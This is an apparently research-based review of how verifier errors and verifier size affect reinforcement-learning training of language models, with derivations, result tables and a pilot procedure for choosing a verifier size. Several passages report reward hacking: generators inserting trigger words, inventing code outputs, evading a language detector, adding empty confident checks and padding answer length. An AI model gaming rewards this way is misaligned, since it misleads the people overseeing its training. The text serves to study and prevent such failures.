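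**The update.** Let a single parameter z control the generator's choice, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so that raising z makes wrong answers more likely. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p for a wrong answer and −p for a correct one. GRPO multiplies each gradient by its advantage, and the average over both kinds of answer is

p · (−J(1 − p)/σ) · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · (Jp/σ) · (−p) = −(J/σ)·p(1 − p)

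**The change in p.** A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With learning rate η, this gives

rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If J is 0, the generator doesn't change on average. If J is below 0, wrong answers become more common until they dominate. A lower positive J only slows learning. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

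They tested this by training a 3B generator on about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, which they flipped at random to produce the error rates they wanted. The generator solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The results after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs, were:

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
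|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row. The claim that verifier errors only slow learning is less certain, because the runs stopped after 1,410 updates, when accuracies for positive J still differed by about 6 points. Rad and colleagues leave the long-run outcome open.

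The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because of σ. When most answers are wrong, a verifier that never accepts wrong answers rejects nearly everything, so σ is small and the few accepted answers get large advantages. If the generator solved each problem 12.8% of the time, J/σ would be about 1.56 for this verifier and 0.68 for the one that accepts 70% of wrong answers. So at equal J, false positives do more harm than false negatives on hard problems.

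The derivation assumes that the generator sometimes produces a correct answer, because if p is exactly 1, the rate of change is zero and no verifier can help. It also assumes small updates, uses averages in place of the chance variation in a real group of eight answers, and includes no penalty for drifting from the reference copy. With such a penalty, p settles between 0 and the reference copy's error rate, and a lower J leaves it closer to that error rate. A noisy verifier then does lower final accuracy, however long training lasts.

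The most questionable assumption is that one false-positive rate applies to all wrong answers. The equation allows the rate to change over time, but if it does, a J measured before training gives only the initial direction.

### A high J can hide a persuasive error

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of ordinary wrong ones. One in a hundred wrong answers is persuasive, perhaps because it ends with a confident but empty check of the result, and the verifier accepts 95% of these. The overall false-positive rate is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 95% = 5.9%, so J is 0.84. Yet, like the trick answers in the previous section, the persuasive answers earn a higher average reward than correct ones (0.95 versus 0.90).

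The previous section's simplified rule, applied again from a start of 40% correct answers, also shows how J changes along the way:

| Round | Correct | Persuasive but wrong | J on the current answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 0.6% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 91.0% | 1.4% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 97.9% | 1.6% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 98.2% | 1.7% | −0.04 |
| 78 | 49.6% | 50.4% | −0.05 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 98.0% | −0.05 |

Training removes the ordinary wrong answers first, because the verifier catches them. Soon almost all the remaining wrong answers are persuasive, so the false-positive rate approaches 95% and J falls toward 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, even though the verifier hasn't changed. Once J is negative, the equation of Rad and colleagues also predicts that accuracy declines.

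The two calculations differ on timing. In the equation, the rate depends on p², so a rare kind of answer spreads very slowly at first. With persuasive answers at 1.7%, the decline would begin roughly 2,000 times more slowly than the initial improvement, and an ordinary training run would end long before the decline was noticeable. Which calculation is closer to a real run depends on how quickly behavior rewarded on one problem spreads to a language model's answers on other problems, which neither calculation includes.

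The problem would be hard to detect in the initial measurement. A sample with 600 wrong answers contains about six persuasive ones, which raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 5.9%, well within the margin of error. Reading the accepted wrong answers works better, because five or six of the roughly 35 would be persuasive. Once a reader has noticed the pattern, the developer can write more answers of that kind, measure their acceptance rate, and compare it with the true-positive rate on the same problems.

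A positive J may not be enough for the generator to improve with real verifiers either. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the generator worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If a judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, an accuracy of 81% means a J of 0.62, and the theory would predict steady learning.

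### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verifier error. The chance of a *random* error depends only on whether the answer is correct, while the chance of a *systematic* error depends on what the problem or the answer contains. The generator can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, so their rates can change during training. Random errors have no pattern for it to learn, so their rates stay constant.

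Two generators, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, were trained on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can compute the true answer. With a perfect verifier, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90%. Later runs added error patterns to the verifier, one at a time.

Moderate random errors delayed learning, as the theory predicts. Systematic rejection of correct answers also delayed it, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to evade the detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic.

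Verifiers that systematically accepted wrong answers did more damage. One accepted any result close enough to the true one. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all answers earned full reward and learning stalled. Other verifiers accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the generator put it at the start of mostly sound solutions, and accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the generator learned to write code followed by an invented output, and accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly", 0.6% with "python" and 85.6% with a perfect verifier.

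To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a pattern. This is the average advantage that answers with the pattern would receive from a perfect verifier. It is positive if the pattern usually accompanies correct answers and negative if it usually accompanies wrong ones. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers, and the outcomes followed two properties that a developer could measure in advance if the pattern were known:

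| | Pattern usually accompanies correct answers | Pattern usually accompanies wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Common before training** | Accuracy levels off too low | Accuracy collapses |
| **Rare before training** | Pattern spreads, accuracy levels off | Pattern tends to fade, little effect |

The persuasive answers in the constructed example belong in the bottom right cell, which suggests that many such errors would disappear without harm. But in these word experiments the verifier also accepted every correct answer, so using a trigger could never earn more reward than answering correctly. It does earn more in the constructed example, and the experiments did not test that case. The "python" runs also show that a pattern can become dominant without this extra reward.

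Another comparison is evidence against using J as the only measure. Egashira and colleagues restricted the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted them on only one side of the true answer. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, so its initial J was higher. But training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed the generator consistently towards overestimates or underestimates.

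All these error patterns were artificial, and the task was simple arithmetic. A language model used as a verifier may have several weaknesses at once, and the developer does not know in advance what they are.

### An 8B generator with flipped rewards and with model judges

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared random errors with those of real model verifiers on the same task. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection and tested it on 90 others. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests that the program passes, minus a small deduction if the answer contains no code block.

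In the main experiment, they inverted all the test results for a whole group of 16 answers with a fixed probability, and drew anew each time the problem came up. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage. At a noise rate of 20%, the generator is pushed in the right direction 80% of the time and in exactly the opposite direction 20% of the time, so on average 60% of the signal remains. Leaving aside the deduction for missing code, the remaining share is 1 minus twice the noise rate, which is also J. The losses below are in percentage points against an average validation reward of 0.890 without noise, measured late in training over three to six runs per setting:

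| Noise rate | J | Change in validation reward | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 0.7 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

With up to 20% noise, the observed loss is under 1 point, but the intervals also include losses of 3 or 4 points. The intervals cover only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so the uncertainty about new problems is larger. At 50% noise, where J is 0, scores varied widely between runs and averaged 0.355, below the generator's score of 0.487 before training.

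How the noise was arranged seemed to matter as well as its rate. Plesner and colleagues applied the same 10% flip rate in three ways. The final reward was 0.883 when they flipped whole groups of answers, 0.863 when they flipped individual answers, and 0.852 when they flipped individual test results. Flipping individual answers scrambles the ranking within a group, whereas group-level flipping leaves each group's ranking either intact or reversed. The two lower rewards come from only two runs each, though.

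They then replaced the unit tests with a language model that read the program and each test and predicted whether the test would pass. Both judges stayed frozen. These are the runs with 4B and 30B verifiers that the first section mentioned, one per judge:

| Source of the reward | Peak validation reward | Final validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3 30B judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
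| Qwen3 4B judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Before training | 0.487 | – |

At its peak, the generator trained with the 30B judge had made about 93% of the improvement achieved by training with executed tests, and the generator trained with the 4B judge had made about 53%. With the 4B judge, validation reward peaked after about 40 steps and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. A later section explains how to recognise this during training.

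Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, so rejecting correct results was not the main problem. The 4B judge had lower *precision*, meaning that a smaller share of what it accepted was correct. Its F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate, was between about 0.72 and 0.85. Random flips at a 30% rate would give a similar F1, about 0.79 if 80% of the tests truly pass. Such flips lowered performance by only 2 points in the earlier experiment, while the 4B judge lowered it by about 20. This difference is what one would expect if the judge's errors followed a pattern.

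These runs are only tentative evidence about the effect of verifier size, partly because there was only one run per judge. Each judge's precision was also measured on its own generator's answers, and precision falls when fewer answers are correct, so the low figure is partly a result of the poor training and may also have contributed to it. The judges also differ in more than size. The 30B model is a later release with a mixture-of-experts design that uses only about 3B parameters per token, so it does less computation per token than the 4B model. A "small" verifier here has half as many parameters as the generator, and much smaller ones remain untested in this set-up.

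Plesner and colleagues qualify their title by stating that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots or establish a threshold for how accurate a verifier has to be.

### Errors that repeat: wrong answer keys and weak tests

Random flips tend to cancel out because a wrong answer that passes one check will probably fail the next, but a wrong entry in an answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang tested this case by replacing the correct answers to maths problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers, after removing the 16% that had seemed wrong but were correct. Training on the resulting key, which covered 12,769 problems, left the generator 9.0 points less accurate on the MATH-500 benchmark than training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points less accurate on competition problems.

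On each of these problems J is zero or negative, because the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts a particular wrong one. The theory predicts that accuracy on the training problems will decline. On new problems, the generator's accuracy did not collapse. It was about the same as, or somewhat lower than, that of a generator rewarded only for putting a final answer in the required box. Probably the generator learned the format from the wrong answer key too, while the wrong answers were of no use on other problems. But when given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

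The results in *Noisy Data is Destructive* and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* conflict less than the titles suggest. With 10% wrong keys, Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points, within Plesner and colleagues' interval for 10% noise. At 50%, wrong keys lowered MATH-500 scores by a little over 3 points, whereas random flips left almost nothing to learn from. With wrong keys, half the problems still had correct keys, and J was 1 for those problems. A noise rate therefore means little without a description of the noise. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers in a similar way.

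Naturally occurring errors also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and found errors in 372 of them (62%). Across five generators with 32B to 685B parameters, training on the original examples gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. A correction method designed for noisy rewards did not reliably restore the lost accuracy.

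Persistent errors are not always harmful. In *When the Reward Suite is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5B code generator on 250 MBPP problems with two different rewards. One used the original tests, about three per problem. The other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem, which catch many more wrong programs. Everything else was identical, with five runs of 400 steps each, and the larger test suite served as the reference evaluator for both.

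The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points without a matching gain in ability. But on held-out problems, the generator trained on weak tests was only 0.20 points worse, with an upper bound of 0.75 at 95% confidence. The share of reward that went to false positives was as high in the first steps as later, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training probably selected errors the generator was already making, and that the generator did not learn to exploit the tests.

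Two things may explain why these errors stayed contained. A correct program nearly always passes weak tests, so a wrong one has no advantage over it. And a wrong program that passes three tests on one problem usually fails the tests on the next, unlike a persuasive phrase that works on every problem. Scale may also matter, since all the generators in the study had 1B to 1.5B parameters, and a stronger one might find more errors to exploit.

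Zhang also tested a measurement that developers can make before training. He sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained generator and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. Ranking the problems by this count predicted where false positives would later earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of the count reflected the reference evaluator's strictness. When Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives, only about 48% were definitely wrong programs, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The number of errors alone would have suggested much more damage than the 0.20 points that training produced.

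## Choosing the verifier's size

Error rates measured before training only roughly predict how a verifier's mistakes will affect the generator. A more direct way to choose a size is to train the same generator with verifiers of several sizes and compare the results. In each size comparison below, the verifier stayed frozen while the generator trained.

### How long a frozen reward model stays useful

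In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the InstructGPT set-up but replaced the human labellers with its 6B reward model. This reference model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models with 3M to 3B parameters learned from 90,000 of them. They then trained a 1.2B generator with PPO against each of these smaller models, which stayed frozen. Because the reference was a model, they could measure true quality throughout training without paying anyone for labels.

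True quality first rose and then fell, while the frozen reward model's own score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues plotted quality against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained generator and its starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the generator's answers have moved from those it would have written at the start. It is 0 before training and grows as training continues. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted well:

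R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the average reference score relative to the starting model's, and α and β are numbers fitted to the runs. Setting the derivative, α − β log d − β, to zero gives the position and height of the peak:

d* = exp(α/β − 1) and R* = β · d*

Beyond the peak, quality declines until the whole gain is gone, which happens at about 2.7 times the peak distance. (The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

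The coefficient α was nearly the same for all reward-model sizes, but β fell by a roughly constant amount each time the reward model doubled in size. Suppose α is 1 and a larger reward model lowers β from 0.5 to 0.4. The peak then moves from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5, and its height rises from 1.36 to 1.79. But at d = 1 the logarithm is zero, so both reward models give the same gain. The advantage of a larger frozen verifier therefore appears late, and a very short trial can miss it.

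Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to answers that drift away from the ones the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models were less affected by this drift, but extra parameters did not help without enough data. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and making four passes over the same comparisons did not help. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally hard to exploit, regardless of their size and amount of training data.

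They also compared generators of 1.2B and 6B parameters, first with a frozen 12M reward model and then with a frozen 3B one. The 6B generator started from a higher score and gained less. Quality peaked at almost the same d for both generators, so the larger one did not exploit the reward model's weaknesses sooner. The gap between the reward model's score and the reference score was also almost the same. With the 12M verifier, the generators were 100 and 500 times the verifier's size, so in these runs the verifier's own size mattered much more than the size ratio.

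That evidence comes from two generator sizes and from models that are very weak by today's standards. Gao and colleagues warn that the curve may no longer hold once models can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

The formula also allows a guess about replacing the verifier during training. If the developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, and α and β stay the same throughout, the predicted score becomes

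R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term is proportional to β, so retraining should help small verifiers most. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when k is large.

### Varying both models

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) makes the widest recent comparison of verifier sizes. The task was writing short stories, and all the models came from the Qwen3 family. The reference evaluator was a 32B model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes was marked as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled more pairs, and judges of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B learned from those labels.

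Each judge came in two versions. The *answer-only* version reads two stories and immediately names the better one. It was trained by ordinary fine-tuning on the labels. The *thinking* version writes out its reasoning first, and was trained with GRPO using a reward for correct verdicts.

The judges then stayed frozen while generators of 0.6B to 8B trained by online DPO (direct preference optimization). For each prompt, the generator wrote two new stories and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts disagreed, the trainer discarded the pair. Otherwise, it raised the probability of the preferred story relative to the other. Runs lasted about 460 steps, with a snapshot every 10.

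The reference compared stories from all the snapshots, and Raychev and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 100 points means that the reference prefers the higher-rated generator's story about 64% of the time. They summarised each run by the average of its five best snapshots:

| Generator | Frozen judge | Answer-only judge | Thinking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |
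| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | about 1326 |

With answer-only judges, the 4B generator kept improving as the judge grew to 8B and then to 14B, more than three times the generator's size. So there is no sign that enlarging the verifier stops helping once it is as large as the generator. The trend was less regular with thinking judges, where the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one.

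Still, the best result came from a generator twice the size of its judge (8B and 4B). It led the 4B generator with the 14B judge by only 15 points, equivalent to winning 52% of comparisons, and each figure comes from a single run. The two pairs are best treated as equal, although the first has 12B parameters in total and the second has 18B.

Raychev and colleagues also fitted a linear model to all 16 runs, using the logarithms of the generator and judge sizes. For answer-only judges, doubling the generator's size was associated with a gain of 176 Elo, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. For thinking judges, the gains were 119 and 116. The model accounts for 95% of the variation between runs, but it has six coefficients for only 16 runs, and nobody has tested it on new runs.

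Averages like these can mislead at a particular starting point. In the table, starting from a 4B generator and a 4B answer-only judge, doubling the generator gains 178 points, while doubling the judge gains only 46. Going from a 4B to a 14B judge gained about 90 points per doubling, well below the fitted 136, so the gains among smaller judges were probably steeper. This pattern favours enlarging a judge that is much smaller than the generator, and enlarging the generator once the two are about equal. With thinking judges, though, the larger judge was the better choice at 12B total parameters, where the 4B generator with the 8B judge beat the 8B generator with the 4B judge by 86 points.

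One result from Raychev and colleagues seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger generators don't exploit a verifier sooner. With the frozen 4B thinking judge, the 8B generator reached its best rating at about step 130 and the 4B generator at about step 320, while the two smaller generators were still near their best when the runs ended. Gao and colleagues measured progress by distance from the starting model, and Raychev and colleagues by training steps. A larger generator might move the same distance from its starting model in fewer steps, but the distance records from the newer experiments are too incomplete to check this. In practice, a judge that worked for 300 steps with a small generator may fail much earlier with a large one.

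### Accurate judges that train worse generators

Developers usually compare verifiers by their accuracy on a fixed test set, because this takes minutes while a training run takes days. On held-out pairs of human-written stories, the thinking judges agreed with the reference more often than the answer-only judges at every size. But generators trained with these answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating than those trained with the thinking judges in seven of eight size pairings. The average difference was 126 Elo in their favour. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in five pairings, though these intervals leave out variation between training runs.

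The same thing happened with different versions of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4B thinking judge at several points in its training, froze each version and used it to train a generator. The judge's accuracy on the test pairs rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better generator than the 300-step version.

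A more accurate judge can lose its advantage as the generator's training continues. In a separate comparison, a generator trained with the fully trained 4B thinking judge reached a peak rating of 803 from the reference around step 320, then fell to 501 by step 460, even as its rating from the training judge kept rising. A generator trained with the original, untrained version of the judge, which was right only about 60% of the time, ended at 542. Training the judge improved its accuracy on the test set and the generator's results for the first few hundred steps, but did not improve the generator's final rating.

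Part of the explanation is that the test set consists of stories by people, whereas during the generator's training the judge compares two of the generator's own stories, which resemble human writing less and less as training proceeds. GRPO also rewarded the thinking judges only for the final verdict, so they may have learned reasoning that gives the right verdict on Reddit stories but fails on other stories. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and have not tested it.

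It also matters which pairs a judge gets wrong. In DPO, the loss for a correctly judged pair is −log σ(bΔ). Δ measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the better story compared with the worse one, and b is a small constant. A wrong verdict reverses the sign and makes the loss −log σ(−bΔ). The gradients of the two losses differ by

b · ∇Δ

so the damage from one wrong verdict depends on ∇Δ, which is different for every pair. If two stories are nearly identical, confusing them changes little. If one of them contains a trick that the generator could use in every story, the mistake pushes it towards that trick. Two judges with 80% accuracy can therefore train very different generators. The discarded pairs add another difference, because each judge contradicts itself on different pairs and so selects different training data.

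Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks two answers correctly, but learning also depends on how far apart it scores them. They proved that when a reward model gives almost the same score to all the answers a generator is likely to write, the generator learns very slowly, even if the reward model always ranks them correctly. They call the spread of these scores the *reward variance*.

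Suppose a generator writes a bad, a mediocre and a good answer with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, ranking them perfectly. Another scores them 0.1, 0.0 and 0.9, ranking one of the three pairs wrong. The plain policy gradient multiplies each answer's probability by the difference between its score and the average score. For the good answer, that difference is 0.01 with the accurate reward model and 0.57 with the less accurate one, so the generator's first step towards the good answer is about 57 times larger with the less accurate model.

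GRPO removes much of this difference because it divides by the standard deviation. The good answer's advantage becomes 1.22 with the accurate model and 1.41 with the other. But when the true differences are tiny, the division also magnifies random error in the scores. A verifier that only accepts or rejects has low reward variance when it accepts or rejects nearly everything, which leaves GRPO with few groups to learn from.

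Reward variance depends on both the verifier and the generator. A verifier may separate a weak generator's answers well but accept almost all of a stronger generator's answers. Razin and colleagues proved that, for this reason, the best reward model for one generator can be a poor choice for another. Ranking verifiers on a fixed test set cannot capture this dependence on the generator.

Their theorem explains why a developer generally shouldn't choose a verifier by accuracy alone. It does not directly explain the reversal between thinking and answer-only judges, because those judges named a winner and gave no scores. Low accuracy is still a warning sign. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models with low scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, typically led to poor results, though the highest-scoring one was not always the best for training.

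### When the reference is also a model

All the results in the Raychev experiments depend on one 32B reference model, which was trained on Reddit votes on human stories. Nobody has shown that it can distinguish good writing from bad in the stories generators produce after hundreds of training steps. It is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, like the judges that performed better. If answer-only judges share some of its preferences, part of their advantage reflects agreement with the reference rather than better stories.

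Raychev and colleagues did a small check with another judge, a Qwen3 model with 235B parameters. It compared 80 pairs of stories from 4B generators and preferred the story from the generator trained by an answer-only judge in 42 of them (52.5%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 63%). That was 17 of 40 pairs when the training judges had 4B parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14B. These results neither confirm nor rule out an advantage for answer-only judges.

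A highly rated generator could also have an obvious fault. When the 4B generator trained with the 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories from its best-rated snapshot began with the same line. A human editor would have noticed this after reading ten of the stories, but the reference compared stories two at a time, so it could not penalise a generator for repeating itself across prompts.

The result on size is probably more robust than the result on thinking, because both versions of the judge gained from more parameters overall. But the design may again favour large judges, because the judges learned from labels that the reference produced, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. A judge that copied the reference perfectly would have made no errors by this measure, and larger judges can copy it more closely. When the labels come from people who disagree or from a faulty answer key,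 a larger verifier also learns the errors in those labels, so size should help less than it did in these experiments.

### Other tasks

On other tasks, the benefit of a larger frozen verifier has ranged from large to barely measurable, and seems to depend on what the verifier has to do.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, found that the verifier's size had a large effect even when it had access to the correct answer. Their 7B generator, AutoTool, answers questions about images and can zoom in on details. A combination of rules and a frozen Qwen2.5 judge determined the reward for a correct answer. The judge received the question, the known answer and the generator's answer, and checked whether the two answers agreed.

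Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, gave the verifier a narrower job. Their generators answered questions about long documents and earned most of their reward for a correct final answer, which did not depend on the verifier. The frozen verifier supplied an extra reward for quoting useful passages. It calculated how surprising the quoted words were without the document, L(s), and with the question and the document, L(s | x, c). The extra reward was

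r = 1 − L(s | x, c) / L(s)

If a passage has an average surprise of 3.0 per token without the document and 0.6 with it, the reward is 0.8.

| Experiment | Generator | Score without the verifier | Score by size of frozen verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, V* (image details) | 7B | 69.1 (before training) | 7B: 80.1; 14B: 85.9; 32B: 88.0; 72B: 90.1 |
| Ma and colleagues, HRBench-8K (large images) | 7B | 63.0 (before training) | 7B: 68.0; 14B: 72.1; 32B: 73.3; 72B: 74.0 |
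| Yu and colleagues, LongBench v2 (long documents) | 8B | 32.8 (trained on final answers only) | 1.7B: 34.6; 4B: 36.2; 32B: 36.8 |
| Yu and colleagues, LongBench v2 | 4B | 30.4 (trained on final answers only) | 1.7B: 35.1; 4B: 35.4; 32B: 36.1 |

On V*, AutoTool made about half of the possible improvement with the 7B judge and 80% of it with the 14B judge. Each further increase in judge size added about 2 points, or about four of V*'s 191 questions. With one run per judge, a difference that small could be chance, but the gain from 7B to 14B is large enough to take seriously.

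This seems to conflict with *General-Reasoner*, whose 1.5B verifier also compared answers with a known one and worked well. That verifier was trained specifically for this task, while the AutoTool judges were general chat models given instructions and seven examples. Training may make up for much of a verifier's small size here. In the story-writing experiments, training a frozen 4B answer-only judge on the reference's labels raised the generator's peak rating from 476 to 961. Training a small verifier on the task is therefore worth trying before moving to a bigger one.

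In the long-document experiments, a 4B verifier gave most of the benefit, and one with eight times as many parameters added only 0.6 points for either generator. The verifier only had to assign the quoted words a higher probability when given the document, and small models copy text well. Its mistakes also couldn't turn a wrong final answer into a right one. The smaller differences in the table are hard to tell from chance. On the longest documents, for instance, the 4B generator scored 35.2 with the 1.7B verifier and 26.4 with the 4B verifier.

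Wang and colleagues trained a 7B generator with frozen reward models of 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B. On chat answers without a known solution, the generator trained with the 7B reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. Its score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, was much lower after adjusting for style. With the 72B reward model, the generator had the best adjusted score, and its answer lengths stayed much more stable. It also scored about 3 points higher on competition maths than with the 7B reward model, while results on code differed by less than 1 point.

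Unlike the 72B reward model, the smaller ones needed extra measures to keep training stable, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The base model could matter as much as size. A reward model built on Qwen3 14B scored 91.7 on RewardBench, slightly below the 92.0 of one built on the older Qwen2.5 7B.

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) used much smaller models in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*. Their reward is the log probability that a frozen verifier assigns to the generator's words, rather than a judgment of the answer, so an answer scores well if its wording is predictable to the verifier. They trained a 0.5B generator with verifiers from 270M to 4B and compared its answers with those of the untrained generator, using GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as references.

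When trained with the 4B verifier, the generator won 70% of comparisons. It won at least 59% with every verifier except a control that had random weights, and the lowest of these results came from the 270M model, the only verifier smaller than the generator. With the random-weights control, the generator still won 55.8%, so a pilot that compares the trained generator only with the untrained one could overstate how much a small verifier contributes. Size was also not the only factor, since a 1.5B Qwen verifier was no better than smaller Qwen models, and the best verifiers came from other families.

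But this reward mostly teaches the generator to imitate the verifier. For whole answers, its average equals

−(entropy of the generator) − KL(generator ‖ verifier)

and it is highest when the generator always writes what the verifier considers most likely. A generator that reached this maximum would have no way to become better than the verifier's own most likely answer. Larger verifiers help partly because they are better models to copy, which is a different advantage from making fewer mistakes as a judge.

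Few of these experiments used a verifier much smaller than its generator. The reward models in *Nemotron-Cascade* and the judges for AutoTool were all at least as large as the generator, and the verifiers in the 4B and 30B code experiments from the previous section were at least half its size. The verifier was less than a tenth of the generator's size only in the experiments of Gao and colleagues and in InstructGPT, which both used models from 2022 or earlier, and in prover-verifier games, where the verifier isn't frozen.

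### Choosing a size with a pilot run

No ratio of verifier size to generator size in this evidence is safe for every task, so choosing the verifier's size requires a trial with the actual generator and task. The following procedure is a suggestion based on the results above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Take three verifiers from the same model family, each about four times the size of the last. For an 8B generator, these could be 0.5B, 2B and 8B, or the nearest available sizes. Train all of them on the same data.
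2. Run them on the labelled sample from the previous section. Drop a verifier if its J is close to zero within problems of similar difficulty, or if it gives the same verdict to every answer in almost every group. Don't rank the others by accuracy.
3. Train the generator with each remaining verifier, from the same checkpoint and with the same problems and settings. Repeat at least one of the runs with a different random seed.
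4. Every 10 or 20 steps, score the generator on held-out problems with the reference evaluator, and record the distance d from the starting model.
5. Choose the smallest verifier whose best score is as good as that of the next larger one, within the variation between repeated runs. If the largest still wins clearly, try a larger one.

One can estimate d by sampling answers from the current generator, averaging the difference between their log-probabilities under the current and the starting generator, and taking the square root of that average.

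The pilot must not be too short, because frozen verifiers of all sizes look alike around d = 1 if the curve of Gao and colleagues applies. The number of steps before the generator peaks varies a lot between set-ups. It was about 40 with the 4B code judge, and 130 to more than 400 for the story generators with the 4B thinking judge. Ideally, the run with the smallest verifier should continue until its reference score has clearly started to fall or it has used the whole budget planned for the real run.

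If that isn't practical, the curve can give a rough forecast. Dividing it by d gives R/d = α − β log d, so the measured values of R/d should fall on a straight line when plotted against log d. Suppose the reference score has risen by 0.90 at d = 1 and by 1.38 at d = 2. Then R/d has dropped from 0.90 to 0.69, which gives α = 0.90 and β = 0.21/log 2, or about 0.30. The predicted peak is at d = e² ≈ 7.4, with a gain of about 2.2. If the main run will stop at d = 4, this verifier is probably large enough, because a bigger one would mainly help at values of d beyond that.

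A real forecast needs more than two points, and small errors in β shift the predicted peak a lot. The curve also comes from scores with no upper limit, so it can't hold for a percentage of correct answers near 100. Nobody has shown that it fits modern generators trained with GRPO.

The number of held-out problems limits how small a difference between runs you can detect. At around 50% accuracy, the difference between two runs has a 95% margin of about ±6 points with 500 problems and ±3 with 2,000, if the two sets of results are independent. Scoring both runs on the same problems usually narrows this margin. Picking the best of 40 snapshots makes every run look better than it is, so it helps to pick the snapshot on one half of the problems and report its score on the other half.

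Generators trained with verifiers of different sizes can also reach the same score with different faults. Before choosing the smaller verifier, the developer should read some answers from each run side by side, including several that the same generator gave to different prompts. This would have exposed the repeated opening line and the increasingly long chat answers within minutes.

A pilot with frozen verifiers is a guide to size only if the verifier will also stay frozen in the real run. If the verifier will be updated, the pilot should update its verifiers too, on the same schedule and with labels from the same source.

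## Calculating the cost of running two models

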